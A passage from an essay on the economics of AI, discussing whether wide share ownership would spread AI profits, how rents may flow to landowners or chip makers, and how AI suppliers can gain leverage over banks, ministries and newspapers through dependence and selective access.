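Wide share ownership would avoid some of this dependence. Anthropic is now a public company, so anyone with a brokerage account can own part of it. If every American household owned an equal share of its $1.5 trillion value and earned 10 per cent a year, each would receive about $1,100, too little to replace a wage. If AI rents did reach an eighth of American output, an equal split would give each household about $28,000 a year.

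In *The Reverse Big Push*, a local economy can get stuck with too much automation even if residents own all the local service firms. Fees for model usage leave the area, so each firm that automates reduces local spending on the others. Residents collect the firms' dividends, but they would need shares in the model supplier to get any of the fees.

Spreading the ownership of one asset can make inequality worse. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows this in a model where access to scarce goods depends on both land ownership and other income. If the people with the least land have the most other income, the two differences offset each other, and dividing the land equally leaves the high earners ahead.

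Shares also give most people income without control. A household with one ten-millionth of Anthropic has no say over whether the company supplies Windsurf. Even if ordinary savers received all the profits, a few managers and large shareholders could still decide who gets access to the model.

Governments could take that decision away from companies, since they can license AI laboratories, restrict their chips or nationalise them. This is a strong reason to doubt that a rich company could simply overrule a state, but it does less to ease worries about power in general, because it moves control of the AI to whoever runs the government. Kulveit and colleagues' concern about a state that doesn't need its citizens is stronger if the state also owns the AI.

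The rents may instead go to others, such as chip makers or landowners. Song shows that cheaper AI makes land more valuable only if people's total spending on AI falls. Suppose people have £100 of basic resources and spend £40 on AI services, leaving £60 for everything else. They spend as much on land as on everything else, so landowners receive £60. If the price of AI services halves and people buy 50% more of them, they spend £30 on AI and landowners receive £70. If they buy three times as many, they spend £60 on AI and landowners receive £40.

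Song's result for computing is similar. The owners of a fixed stock of chips may eventually earn almost nothing, because better software gets more out of each chip. They keep earning rent only while a shortage of capacity limits how much AI people can use. In that case the profits can go to a company like Nvidia while model owners earn little, and income would be just as concentrated. But even with lower profits, a model owner might be able to switch off a hospital's software, which a landowner in one town can't do.

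### Control of access

A company can have power over its customers while earning little or no profit. Suppose a bank pays £1 million a year for a model that runs its fraud checks, and the supplier makes no profit because three rivals would have done the job at cost. After two years, switching to another model would take six months and cost the bank £40 million in extra staff and missed fraud, so a threat to withdraw the model suddenly would be serious. The supplier may not want to use that threat to raise the price, since new customers would hear about it, but it could ask for the bank's data or for its support against a new regulation.

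When a tax authority or an army depends on an AI supplier, the supplier gains influence over government. Competition before the contract is signed keeps the supplier's profit down, but it doesn't help a ministry that has to replace the system quickly. The ministry is safer if it already runs a second supplier's model alongside the first, even though that costs more.

AI companies can also grant access as a favour. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley an advantage over their competitors by letting them use GPT-4 early. Anthropic chooses which organisations can use Mythos. If a government had to ask a company for the best tool for defending its networks, the company would have influence over national security whatever price it charged. Song's model leaves out such control, but Song notes that the right to control an asset can matter beyond the income it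 brings.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts that information produced for the public good, such as news, will rely more on governments and other patrons as AI changes the market for it. A newspaper that has lost its readers to AI summaries and lives on a government grant may hesitate to investigate the government. The paper proposes that producers of information bargain together, so that Google could not simply replace one newspaper's football report with another's.

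High profits may reflect only a better product or a temporary shortage, such as the one that raised the price of Anthropic's short-notice computing. However much a company earns, it has no power over customers who would lose little by leaving.

Measuring a supplier's power would require knowing how long a customer needs to replace it, what the customer loses in the meantime, and whether the supplier can refuse service at will. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. None of these measures appears in a company's accounts.

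Korinek and Vipra would base an equal-access rule for AI models on American utility law, which requires electricity companies to treat similar customers alike. They note that the EU's Digital Markets Act normally applies only to companies that have met its size criteria for three years, which is longer than ChatGPT had existed when they wrote.
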